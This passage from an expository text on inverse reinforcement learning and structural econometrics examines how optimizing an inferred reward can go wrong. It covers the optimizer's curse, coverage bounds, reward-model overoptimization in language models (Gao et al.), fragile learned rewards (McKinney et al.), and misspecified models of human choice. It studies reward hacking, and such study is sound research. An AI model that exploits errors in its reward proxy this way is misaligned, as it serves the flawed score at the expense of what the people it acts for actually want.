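The dynamics of this problem barely change between training and testing. The evaluation uses other trips on the same road network, so a given turn still leads to the same road. The reward helps instead because each destination creates a separate planning problem, and the same road preferences apply to all of them, including destinations that are rare in the records. The results show generalization across trips but leave untested whether the preferences would give good predictions on a network with different roads.

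*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) reports a rare test of a structural forecast against a randomized experiment. The program paid families when their children attended school, and the government introduced it in randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from before the subsidy began. The model's predictions of the subsidy's effects matched the experimental results reasonably well.

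Nobody in the data used for estimation had received the subsidy, but children's wages varied. A family that sends a child to school gives up that wage, so how families respond to differences in wages is evidence of how they would respond to a payment for attendance. Data on past attendance without wages would not have been enough to make the forecast. Like the toll on the highway, the subsidy changes a payoff and leaves the dynamics alone.

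*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares economic models with methods that only fit behavior. Both predict people's certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of money that they consider as good as a given lottery. The researchers fit each model to data from one *domain*, such as a particular group of subjects and set of lotteries, and test it on another. The economic models derive choices from a few parameters for attitudes to risk, while black-box algorithms such as random forests learn the relationship between lotteries and answers without a theory of preferences.

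The black-box algorithms predicted better within a single domain, but the economic models predicted better across domains. The ant experiment showed a similar reversal, with GAIL doing better on the original body and the inferred reward doing better on the altered one. But each lottery answer is a single decision with no later states, so the study has no dynamics to change. It tests whether a theory of preferences extends to new people and new lotteries, not whether an optimizer can still use an inferred reward when its actions have different effects.

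## Optimizing an inferred reward beyond the demonstrated situations

Economists use an inferred reward to predict what the people they observed will do, while engineers train a machine to maximize it. Rawat and Rust describe the engineers' hope that a machine trained on the inferred reward in simulation will act in line with human preferences, even in situations missing from a limited set of demonstrations. But the demonstrations provide the least evidence about the reward in those situations.

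This matters less for prediction than for control. People follow their true preferences, so they keep avoiding a bad road whatever an analyst infers about it. A machine that maximizes the inferred reward will take the bad road if the error about that road is large enough.

Kang and colleagues describe economists as demanding more accurate rewards than engineers do, although we might expect the reverse. DDC researchers aim for the exact reward because economists want to simulate changes with it, while IRL researchers usually settle for a set of rewards compatible with the data.

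### One overrated route

Suppose the driver can take any of 10,000 routes home from the office. All take the same time except one through a freight yard, which takes ten minutes longer. The true reward is −0.5 per minute, so the yard route's reward is 5 lower than that of the others. An analyst fits a flexible reward to 1,000 recorded trips, and by bad luck the fitted reward for the yard route is 3 higher than for the others, as if that route saved six minutes.

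This error barely affects the forecast. Under the logit rule, the analyst predicts that the driver takes the yard on 0.2% of trips, while the true share is below one in a million. The log also gives little evidence that the inferred reward is wrong. If it were right, a log of 1,000 trips would contain about two through the yard on average, and 13% of such logs would contain none.

A machine that maximizes the inferred reward drives through the yard on every trip and takes ten minutes longer. It does this even if that route scores only slightly higher than each of the other 9,999.

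More data from the same city would help. The false reward predicts about 20 trips through the yard in 10,000, so a log of 10,000 trips with none through the yard would be strong evidence against it. But if the yard's gate was locked throughout the recorded period and has since opened, more trips from that period would not reveal the error.

### Why machines drop the taste shocks

The loss in this example depends on how the machine chooses its actions. If it used the logit rule with the same false reward, it would enter the yard on 0.2% of trips and lose about a second per trip on average. Engineers usually want a machine that always takes the action with the highest value (the limit as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero), because they regard the randomness in the demonstrations as noise.

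Economists count the taste shocks as part of what people want. During the roadworks, the driver gets an average value of −6.69 by seeing each day's shock before choosing a road. A car that always takes the back road gives the driver −7. The difference is equivalent to about 38 seconds of driving, and it arises because the car has no information about when the driver would prefer the other road.

The car cannot recover this loss by copying the driver's randomness. If it takes the highway on a random 27% of trips, the average falls to −7.27, because its random choices don't match the days when the highway appeals. So if its reward is correct, a machine that can't observe the shocks does best to ignore them. But if the reward is wrong, ignoring the shocks also removes the randomness that kept the car out of the freight yard on most trips.

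### A bound on the error

Low error on the demonstrations does guarantee something about a new policy, as long as that policy stays close enough to them. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\beta$ makes the shares add up to 1. The total discounted value of the policy is then its average reward per step, weighted by these shares, divided by $1-\beta$. If an analyst uses an inferred reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$, the error in the policy's value is

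$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big].$$

The analyst can measure fit only on the demonstrations, where the shares are $d_D(s,a)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $d_D(s,a)$, and replacing the ratio of the shares by its largest value, gives

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\beta}\;\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\;\sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\,\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big|.$$

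The last factor is the average reward error on the demonstrations. The ratio measures *coverage*, or how much more often the new policy uses any state-action pair than the demonstrators did.

Suppose the average error is 0.01, the largest ratio is 100 and the discount factor is 0.95. The bound is then $0.01 \times 100 / 0.05 = 20$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20 in total, so the bound is uninformative. For the demonstrated policy, the ratio is 1 and the bound is 0.2.

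Errors as large as the larger figure can occur. Suppose the inferred reward is correct except on one state-action pair, where it is 1 instead of 0. If the demonstrators spent 1% of their time on that pair, the average error is 0.01. A policy that spends all its time there has a ratio of 100 and a true value of 0, but its value under the inferred reward is 20.

If the demonstrators never used a pair that the new policy uses, the ratio is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Logit behavior avoids this in theory, because it gives every available action some probability, but in practice the ratio can still be enormous. If a car can reach some street only by taking ten turns in a row, each of which the driver takes about 12% of the time, the driver reaches it about once in 1.7 billion trips.

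The same argument applies when the dynamics change. The shares $d_\pi$ then come from the new environment and the shares $d_D$ from the old one, so a change that sends the machine to new places raises the ratio even if the machine's policy stays the same.

The machine chooses a policy that scores at least as well as any other under $\hat r$, so its regret is at most the amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the value of the chosen policy plus the amount by which it underestimates the value of the best one. If the demonstrators were nearly optimal, their data cover the best policy well. The main concern is then overestimating the value of the chosen policy, which was selected only after the data were collected.

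The bound can also be too pessimistic. If the inferred reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, every policy's value is wrong but the policies are still ranked correctly, so regret is zero. Regret is also zero if the inferred and true rewards are shaping-equivalent under the old dynamics.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. It is hard to collect data that avoid this problem. Suppose an environment has 200 bad policies, each confined to its own states. Their shares of the demonstrations add up to at most 1, so at least one of them accounts for no more than 0.5%. A learned reward that gives that policy the top score but is right everywhere else has an average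 error of at most 0.005, and optimizing it leads to the bad policy. A test error of 0.005 therefore cannot rule out this outcome, however the demonstrations are distributed.

### How optimization selects errors

These are worst cases, but ordinary estimation errors can also cause problems, because an optimizer picks the option with the highest estimate rather than one at random. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error happened to be positive.

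*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the effect with three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The average highest estimate rises to about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

The overrating is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* reports its size for three options at increasing spacings between their true values, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

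| Gap between true values | Average overrating of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error in the original paper made the effect seem to disappear much faster than it does. The paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the curse affects the estimate of value and not necessarily the decision. When all the options are equally good, the person is disappointed with the chosen one but no worse off than with any other.

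Picking the option with the highest estimated reward does lead to worse choices when the errors are larger for worse options, which is likely if people demonstrate good behavior more often than bad. Suppose 100 common options have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 100 options have a true value of −1, and people choose them a hundredth as often. Standard errors usually grow with the inverse square root of the amount of data, so the errors for these rare options would be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 0.25 among the common options and about 1.5 among the rare ones. An optimizer therefore almost always picks a rare option, whose estimated value is about 1.5 but whose true value is −1.

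Gelman's post also describes decision trees, in which someone averages over uncertain events and picks the best action after each one. These trees have the same structure as the Bellman equation, which takes a maximum in every state and averages over the states that follow. Each maximum passes its overestimate back to earlier states. If every state has two equally good actions that lead to the same next states, and their reward errors are independent with standard deviation 0.1, the better-looking action is overrated by 0.056 on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, these overestimates add up to 1.1 over an endless sequence of new states.

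The economist's soft value has a smaller bias of the same kind. The log-sum averages over the actions instead of picking one, so small errors mostly cancel. In this example, with $\sigma = 1$, the bias is about 0.0025 per step, less than a twentieth of the 0.056 from maximizing. A welfare forecast that keeps the taste shocks is therefore much less sensitive to small random errors than the value a maximizing machine computes for its own policy.

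Smith and Winkler correct for selection with hierarchical Bayesian models, as do Gelman and his coauthors in independent work published a year later. These models shrink each estimate toward the group average, and shrink noisy estimates more. With the right amount of shrinkage, the estimates for rare options would fall back below those for common ones. Choosing that amount requires knowing how noisy each estimate is, which a neural network does not provide for states unlike any in its training data. Analysts can also penalize departures from demonstrated behavior or use deliberately pessimistic estimates. None of these methods removes the systematic errors caused by a wrong model of how people choose.

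### New policies trained on learned rewards

Experiments can test this by fixing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. In the transfer tests with mazes and simulated robots, the new policy was trained in a changed environment, but a reward can also fail in the environment where it was learned.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) inferred rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In each comparison, a simulated judge chose between two short stretches of behavior, and the log-odds of its preferring the first equaled the first's true total reward minus the second's. A policy called the *sampler* generated the behavior while training on the latest version of the learned reward. After this process ended, they froze the reward and trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, called the *relearner*.

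They first used the simulated half-cheetah, varying the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000 per run. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning, and each run had five relearners, which were new policies trained on that run's reward model. As the sampler trained longer, it earned more true reward, but the relearners earned less.

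McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because a well-trained sampler mostly runs well. The judge then has few chances to compare bad running with slightly better running, so the reward model learns little about the difference. A new policy begins by moving badly, so it starts where the reward model has the least data. The same setup in a small gridworld did not show the effect, although the learned reward moved further from the true reward the longer the sampler trained.

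Another gridworld shows the mechanism more directly. It is a 20 by 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside. With a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The network had overestimated the reward of some outside squares, and when the estimate for one of them was higher than any inside the room, the best policy under the model was to go to that square.

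When the rewards from five networks were averaged, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed. Averaging helps because optimization favors squares whose rewards are overestimated, and averaging shrinks those errors. If the five networks' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the largest error among 100 squares would fall from about 2.5 to 1.1. Averaging would not reduce an error that all the networks share.

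These environments are simple and the judge was a formula, which limits how far the results generalize. Comparisons also differ from demonstrations, but McKinney and colleagues note that comparisons carry more information about the reward, so demonstrations are unlikely to be safer in this respect. They also cite contrary evidence from Ni and colleagues' f-IRL, where new policies trained on the learned rewards matched the expert.

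A researcher who reports only the sampler's performance has evaluated the policy but not the reward, which may have served only to help train the policy. In econirl's bus simulation, the deep IRL method also produced an accurate policy but a poor reported reward.

### How the true reward falls as optimization continues

Optimization is a matter of degree, and an engineer can stop early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how the damage grows as optimization continues. It used GPT-3 models, now several generations old, to write answers to prompts. In practice, people compare such answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. Measuring the true effect of optimization this way would take too many human judgments, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Gao and colleagues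 trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's judgments, then optimized the answers to score well on the proxies.

They used two methods. *Best-of-n sampling* generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is the same kind of selection as in Smith and Winkler's example. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far a method had moved from the original policy, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. The gold score, relative to its starting level, followed

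$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(A - B d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(A - B \log d),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers that depend on the method and the proxy model.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = A/2B$, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{A/B-1}$, and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show when to stop optimizing.

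Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The curves fell less steeply when the proxy model was larger. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

Random noise cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score then rises with the proxy score by the fraction

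$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value, so more selection never lowers the true value. The true value can fall only if this relationship does not hold, as in the example with 200 options, where the worse options are also noisier.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, since the experiments do not separate the two causes. The gold model was correct by definition, so the curves leave out any gap between what human judges choose and what they want.

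Fresh comparisons can let the policy move further before the gold score peaks. If an engineer collects new data and retrains the proxy $k$ times at equal distances, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that the final gold score rises by $B d \log k$. The derivation assumes that $A$ and $B$ stay the same each time, and it has to fail for very large $k$. Each new batch of data comes from the situations that the policy has recently started to visit, so the coverage ratio in the bound starts again from 1.

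### Clones in unfamiliar states

A clone also makes errors, but training limits them differently, by fitting the clone's probabilities directly to the log. To lose ten minutes on every trip in the city with 10,000 routes, a clone would have to give the freight yard nearly all of its probability. This would fit the log extremely badly, since every recorded trip took another route. The time lost is proportional to the probability wrongly assigned, so a clone that gave the yard 0.2% would lose about a second per trip.

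In a state that no demonstrator entered, the clone's action depends on how the fitted model happens to generalize, and it may be as bad as anything an optimizer would choose. But nothing in the clone's training steers it toward such states, and on unchanged roads it reaches them only by making mistakes. It also doesn't choose an action because the action's reward was overestimated.

A change in dynamics can push the clone into states the demonstrations don't cover, as in Fu and colleagues' altered maze. There, even a poor inferred reward may be better than none. Suppose 100 actions are available, their true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the inferred values have independent errors of the same size. A clone that chooses arbitrarily gets 0 on average. An optimizer that picks the action with the highest inferred value gets a true value of about 1.8 on average, while the inferred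 value is about 3.5. It greatly overestimates the action's value but still does much better than the clone.

Optimizing an inferred reward is therefore most dangerous when the machine can choose whether to enter unfamiliar states. It may give up a good familiar option for an unfamiliar one that is worse but has a higher inferred reward, which a clone rarely does. This may partly explain why IRL did worse than cloning in Villin and colleagues' single-environment comparison, although the existence of different rewards that fit the old environment equally well would also explain it.

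### When a reward extrapolates well

Coverage is not always necessary. The bound allows the error in each state to be unrelated to the errors everywhere else, but a reward with few parameters ties them together. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$, and the analyst uses the right features, then the error in any state is

$$\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) = (\hat\theta - \theta)\cdot f(s,a).$$

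This depends on how accurately the analyst estimated the weights and how large the features are. The formula doesn't include whether anyone has visited the state.

Suppose only minutes matter to the driver. From the original 10,000 trips at the fork, the analyst estimates a cost of 0.5 per minute, with a standard error of about 0.008. A new bridge offers a nine-minute trip home. Nobody has crossed it, so the coverage ratio is infinite. The analyst can still forecast that the driver will use the bridge on 59% of trips, and a car that minimizes inferred cost correctly takes it every time. The car would choose just as well among 1,000 new roads. A single weight scores them all, so there are no separate errors for the car to select on, and the ranking is right as long as the weight has the right sign.

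The structural estimators beat the clone on the rarely visited squares of econirl's gridworld by optimizing the reward they had inferred. The simulations of lower Danish car taxes rely on the same kind of extrapolation. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests, since simulating a policy is cheaper than trying it on the public first.

An inferred reward extrapolates well only if it includes the features that matter to people and gives them the right functional form. If the bridge is high and the driver is afraid of heights, a reward based on minutes omits the driver's reason for avoiding it. A reward can also include the right feature in the wrong form. Suppose people in the log drive between 40 and 60 miles per hour and prefer to go faster within that range. A linear reward for speed fits their choices well and gives a reasonable forecast for a road with a limit of 65, but a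 machine that maximizes this reward drives as fast as the car can go. In both cases, a small error within the data becomes a large one outside it, and a log from ordinary roads would not reveal the problem.

An engineer who does not know the right features tends to use a neural network, which can represent almost any reward. This avoids choosing the wrong formula but gives up the restrictions that made the forecast for the bridge possible.

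### Governments that optimize against estimated models

Economists also use estimated models to choose policies. A government may choose the tax rate with the highest predicted welfare, in which case it is optimizing the preferences inferred in the model. The chosen policy is likely to turn out worse than predicted because, as Smith and Winkler show, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

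Governments usually compare far fewer options than machines do. If ten tax packages are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the one with the highest estimate is overrated by 1.5 standard errors on average. A machine that chooses between two equally good actions in each of 100 states has $2^{100}$ policies to choose from. If the errors are independent and the machine spends equal time in every state, the policy with the highest estimate is overrated on average by 5.6 times the standard error of any fixed policy's value.

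People also continue to make their own choices after a tax reform. If the government misjudges how much they like driving, it sets the wrong tax, but they still decide whether to buy a car based on their true preferences, which limits the damage. Nothing similar limits the damage when a machine acts directly on the inferred reward.

Economics has a related difficulty, because people may know that a government will act on the estimates. Chemla and Hennessy (2021), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, study an econometrician who infers a parameter from firms' behavior and reports it to a government, which later sets policy based on it. Firms anticipate the policy change and adjust in advance, so their behavior reflects both the parameter and the policy they expect. Standard practice assumes that firms expect the current policy to continue, so the econometrician attributes all of their behavior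 to the parameter.

A linear example shows what can go wrong. Let the true parameter be $u$ and the current policy 0. Observed behavior is $m = u + c g$, where $g$ is the policy that firms expect and $c$ is the strength of their response. The econometrician ignores $g$ and reports $\hat u = m$, and the government sets $g = \hat u$. Firms foresee this, so $\hat u = u + c \hat u$, which gives

$$\hat u = \frac{u}{1-c}.$$

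If $c$ is −1, the estimate is half the true value. If $c$ is 0.5, it is twice the true value, and if $c$ is 2, it always has the wrong sign. Chemla and Hennessy find the same three kinds of bias in a more general model. The estimate is right only when the true parameter happens to justify keeping the current policy.

The US corporate tax cut of 2017 illustrates how large the bias can be. Companies can deduct interest payments from taxable profits, so debt becomes less attractive when they expect a lower tax rate. An econometrician who doesn't allow for this expectation sees companies borrowing little and infers that bankruptcy must be costly for them. In a calibrated example, the estimated cost of bankruptcy is eight times too high.

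Their remedy is to make the model's firms expect the policy that the estimates will produce. The econometrician assumes a provisional policy, infers the parameter, works out the best policy for that parameter, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In the linear example, the final estimate is exactly $u$, but the process converges only if $c$ is between −1 and 1. At $c = -1$, behavior under the right policy is the same for every value of $u$, so the econometrician cannot infer the parameter from this statistic, although that would have been possible if nobody had planned to act on the estimate.

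People who know that a machine will optimize the reward inferred from their driving might drive differently to influence it. The driver's log doesn't have this problem if the driver never knew. Copying or summarizing behavior would not solve the problem, because the recorded behavior itself would have changed. In 2019, Chemla and Hennessy found a similar bias when governments base policy on quasi-experiments.

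## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Unlike cloning, IRL depends on a behavioral model. If people choose badly because they are misinformed, forgetful or impatient, a clone repeats their bad choices. IRL with the usual behavioral model treats the same choices as evidence of what people want, and a machine that optimizes the inferred reward may do things that none of those people would.

### A shortcut the driver does not know

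Suppose a side road would get the driver home in 6 minutes instead of the highway's 10. The driver has never noticed it and uses it only once for every 1,000 trips on the highway, when a passenger gives directions. The analyst knows the road and its travel time, and has already estimated from other choices that each minute of driving costs the driver 0.5. The inference then goes as follows:

1. The odds of taking the side road rather than the highway are 1 to 1,000, so the log-odds are −6.9.
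2. Under the logit rule, the log-odds equal the difference in total reward, so the side road must be worth 6.9 less than the highway.
3. The side road saves four minutes, which should make it worth 2 more.
4. Something else about the side road must therefore lower its reward by 8.9, as much as 17.8 minutes of driving.

The resulting model reproduces the driver's choices exactly. The error enters at the second step, because the logit rule assumes that the driver compared both roads on every trip. On nearly every trip, the driver wrongly believed that the highway was the fastest way home and never considered the side road, but the analyst inferred that the driver disliked the side road.

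On the old roads, the mistake adds no new cost. A machine that maximizes the inferred reward takes the highway every time and arrives four minutes later than it could, as the driver usually does. To use the reward elsewhere, though, the analyst has to decide what the driver dislikes about the side road. A natural guess is that the driver dislikes small roads. Suppose the machine then has to cross a district where the direct route uses one small road:

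| Route | Time | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by one small road | 8 minutes | −4 | −12.9 |
| Ring road | 25 minutes | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The machine takes the ring road and wastes 17 minutes. If the direct route used two small roads, the machine would take a detour of up to 35 minutes. A driver who knew both routes would take the direct one on 99.98% of trips.

A clone can have this problem too. If its inputs include travel time and road type, it may learn to avoid small roads and keep doing so in the new district. Under the logit rule with the same inferred numbers, it would take the ring road on 60% of trips, while the maximizing machine would take it on all of them. A clone that only memorized choices on the old roads would not learn this general avoidance, but what it memorized would not help it choose routes in the new district.

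The wrong reward also leads to wrong forecasts. If the city put up a sign for the shortcut, the driver would start choosing it over the highway 88% of the time. The analyst would predict no change, because the model assumes that the driver already knew about the shortcut.

### Why more data does not help

With 1,001 trips in the log, one of them by the side road, the standard error on the inferred dislike is about 1.0. With a thousand times as many trips in the same proportions, it falls to 0.03. The analyst is then almost certain that the driver would spend 17.8 minutes to avoid a small road, but this estimate is as wrong as before. More trips from the same city would have exposed the freight-yard error because it came from chance, whereas here they make the analyst more confident in the false reward.

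Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general case. Let $f$ be the behavioral model that the analyst assumes, written as a function from rewards to policies, and $g$ the way the person really chooses. If the true reward is $r$, the log reveals the policy $g(r)$, and the analyst looks for a reward $\hat r$ that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

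$$f(\hat r) = g(r).$$

This equation describes the result with unlimited data. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to $\hat r$, but bringing $\hat r$ closer to $r$ requires a better $f$. In the driver's case, $g(r)$ is a policy that almost never uses the side road, and the logit rule can produce that policy only if the side road carries a large penalty.

### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

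In a 2017 post on IRL with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans distinguish errors about the actions a person can take, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

An analyst who wrongly believes that a person could have taken an action may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it. The shortcut is an example, since a driver cannot choose a road they don't know about. Researchers call this problem *choice set misspecification*. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) for the finding that such errors can be catastrophic.

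Even deciding what counts as an action can require assumptions. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. The mental process behind the blow determines whether it is evidence about the pilot's values, but video doesn't show that process. An analyst who uses a standard program to label actions in the video therefore assumes an answer without examining it.

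Analysts can easily misjudge what people know because beliefs, like rewards, are unobserved. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee. Similarly, if an analyst assumes perfect memory, someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password may appear to prefer resetting it.

The third kind of error concerns behavior over time. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her reward by 1 whenever she does it, and finishing later lowers it a little more. A perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it, but many people put off tasks they care about.

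We can see why with a simple form of impatience. Suppose the work is worth $-1$ to Alice and finishing is worth 4, but on any given day she counts everything after that day at half its value. Working today is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ to her. Planning to work tomorrow is worth $0.5 \times (-1 + 4) = 1.5$, less a little for the delay. So she waits, and the next day she faces the same choice and waits again. On the last day the alternative is never finishing, which is worth 0, so she works.

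In the simulation, Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL with two behavioral models. The first assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from some logit noise. After she had waited six days, IRL with this model assigned a very high probability to finishing the task being worth less to her than the effort it took. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only if her choices were very noisy. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to the immediate future. With this model, IRL never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

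If recording had stopped after six days, the first model would have produced a confident but wrong answer. Online services often have similar records, which cover many people for short periods and include little about how their plans turned out.

Long plans also make it harder to detect a wrong model from its predictions. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that represents the goal could get all 100 right, but a small mistake about how the person pursues it could make the model wrong on more than one day. The model with the wrong reward would then predict better than the nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a real goal shows up in the details of how someone works, which would favor the right model. They reply that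 simpler models have sometimes predicted better anyway. For example, language models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted text better than models built on its grammatical structure.

### Why simplicity does not identify the true reward

An analyst might try to avoid assuming a behavioral model by learning it from the log together with the reward. But several combinations fit the log equally well:

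| How the driver chooses | What the driver wants |
|---|---|
| Compares both roads by the logit rule | Dislikes minutes and strongly dislikes the side road |
| Uses the logit rule but considers the side road on only 0.11% of trips | Dislikes minutes, with no feeling about the side road |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Uses the logit rule in reverse, so worse options are more likely | Likes minutes and strongly likes the side road |

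According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm can't reliably learn the reward and the behavioral model together from one stream of data by preferring the simplest combination. There will always be degenerate solutions that fail to solve the problem satisfactorily, even though scientists often use simplicity to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

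The table suggests why. The reversed logit rule is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds a minus sign, yet it implies the opposite reward. The account based on habits needs only a description of the policy. An accurate account would have to include which roads the driver has noticed and how they remember those roads. This makes it more complicated than any of the false accounts, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

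This problem is in addition to the potentials that an analyst cannot rule out even with the right behavioral model. An anchor restriction does not solve it, because the second and fourth rows can fit the data under any anchor the analyst is willing to reinterpret. The analyst needs information from outside the log about how people choose.

### Which errors are harmless

Some wrong assumptions do little damage. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst can be wrong by any amount about $\sigma$, the scale of the noise in a person's choices, and still rank all policies correctly in the original environment. A wrong $\sigma$ only rescales the inferred reward, so a car that minimizes driving time behaves the same whether or not $\sigma$ is right.

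Bayesian IRL uses a softmax over $Q$, where $Q$ assumes optimal choices later on, so it infers the highest $Q$ for whichever action the person takes most often. If people take the best action most often in every state, the inferred reward has the right optimal policy under the original dynamics. This holds however they distribute their mistakes among the other actions, so the analyst's formula for the noise can be wrong. The shortcut example doesn't meet the condition because the driver takes the best road least often.

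Errors about discounting are harder to tolerate. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can give up 900 units of reward now to get 1,000 next year. The two amounts are worth the same to the person, who makes the exchange half the time. An analyst who knows both amounts but assumes a factor of 0.91 values the later reward at 910. To explain why the person accepts only half the time, the analyst must infer a dislike of the exchange itself, equal to 10 units. As long as the 1,000 arrives a year later, this inferred dislike cancels the analyst's error. But in a new environment where the payment arrives immediately, a machine with the inferred reward would refuse to give up 900 units for 909.

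A smaller error in the discount factor does not guarantee a smaller error in the reward. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.901 and the amounts are 9,000 and 10,000, the inferred dislike is again 10.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this. To compare two rewards, they remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potentials and overall scale, and measure the distance between what remains. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exactly opposed. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between the inferred and true rewards, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This holds for every behavioral model whose predictions don't change when the analyst adds a potential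 to the reward, including perfect optimality and the logit rule.

The same is true of the assumed dynamics, which here are what the person expects to happen. Suppose a bridge closes on 1% of days, adding 100 minutes to the trip, but the driver believes it closes on 2%. The driver acts as if the bridge took an extra minute on average, and the analyst infers a dislike of bridges worth 0.5. If a closure added 1,000 minutes, the same mistaken belief would lead the analyst to infer a dislike of 5.

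Structural econometricians usually rule out such errors by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point out that IRL methods that never estimate the dynamics still make this assumption implicitly, because they use the recorded transitions as if people had expected them.

In both examples, the error in the reward is the error in the assumption multiplied by the stakes. The theorems allow rewards of any size, so no error in the assumption is small enough to be safe. An analyst who could credibly limit the stakes would get a better guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards as one way around their results, but warn that the analyst would have to ensure that the set still contained the true reward.

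### When people hardly care

A third theorem in the same paper covers small differences between the assumed policy and the real one, whatever their cause. For any behavioral model that varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can bring the distance between the inferred reward and the true one as close to 1 as we like.

The fork example shows how this can happen. A driver who dislikes each minute by 0.01 takes the highway over the slower back road on 51% of trips, while one who likes each minute by 0.01 takes it on 49%. If the first driver also had a slight habit of favoring the back road, which lowered the highway's share to 49%, an analyst who ignored the habit would infer that the driver likes time on the road, and a machine acting on that inference would take the slower road every time.

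How much this matters depends on the environment where the machine is used next. At the fork, the reversed preference leaves the driver only 0.04 worse off per trip. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of rewards, so by that measure this is the worst possible error. But a machine that has learned a positive reward for driving might choose a two-hour route in a city that offered one, which would leave the driver 1.1 worse off than a ten-minute trip. Errors about weak preferences cause large losses of reward only when the options in the new environment differ much more.

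### When a small modeling error has a bounded effect

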